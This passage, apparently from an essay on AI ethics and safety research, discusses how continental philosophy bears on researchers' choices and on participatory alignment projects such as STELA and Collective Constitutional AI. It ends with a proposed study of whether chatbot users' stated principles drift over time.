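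The interviews suggest that money and status, as well as beliefs, influence what researchers study. One researcher abandoned a $300,000 study after losing a grant, while another said that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. A doctoral student described slipping social questions into a thesis that had to look like ordinary AI research. A woman working on theory feared that colleagues would dismiss studies of people as "'woman' research". A researcher who agrees with Lazar and Nelson may still be unable to follow their advice.

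The sample probably makes the field look more united than it is, because Bo and colleagues interviewed volunteers recruited mainly through a conference meant to unite safety and ethics. Even in this group, one interviewee said that the attempts to bridge the two "didn't quite work this year". Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", or adding a few human participants to make a study look rigorous. Their subject extends beyond STS to include a drug-style trial of a chatbot, but it leaves out a history of the laboratory that built the chatbot, which STS would cover.

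### Phenomenology without the complaint

In this work, Dean and colleagues borrow most clearly from continental philosophy. They call the limits on what each field investigates "irreducibly phenomenological", meaning that researchers learn from textbooks, advisers and journals what to care about, and that this shapes which problems they notice before they define any of them. They also cite Hubert Dreyfus, who drew on Heidegger to criticise early AI. Their co-author Gilbert belonged to a safety research centre, so phenomenology reached AI safety here through someone who worked in the field.

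However, Dean and colleagues kept only part of what their sources offered. They cite *The Uncontrollability of the World* by Hartmut Rosa, a German sociologist in the tradition of the Frankfurt School. Rosa argues that modern people try to bring everything under control and so lose the encounters with the world that make life worth living. Dean and colleagues use this critic of control as a reference on good design, citing him where they write that designers have to "manage" how their technical choices depart from the world and intervene in it.

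STELA and Collective Constitutional AI contain even less continental philosophy, at least as Valenzuela and Harding describe them. The closest continental thinker is Jürgen Habermas, whose work influenced the theory of deliberative democracy. STELA's participants exchange reasons before the researchers write any rules, which is roughly what he recommends. But he would also expect participants to be able to challenge the result, whereas the company decides what to do with it. A follower of Heidegger could object more strongly that both projects turn what people care about into training material.

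The companies may have adopted participation because it came without this objection. The evidence fits that explanation, since both projects give engineers a list of rules, whereas phenomenology gives them a reason to distrust lists. But the two companies also ran these experiments themselves, and people are more likely to use a method they have developed than one they read about. Too few projects exist to separate the two explanations.

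Engineers could test part of the continental critique. Lambert's doubt that people have stable preferences is a milder version of Marcuse's claim that their wants are manufactured. A company could ask 1,000 people for their principles, train a chatbot on those principles, let the same people use it for a year and then ask again. It would need a comparison group that had not used the chatbot, because opinions change anyway. If the users' principles had moved towards the chatbot's habits, their approval in the second survey would be poor evidence that the company had got their values right.
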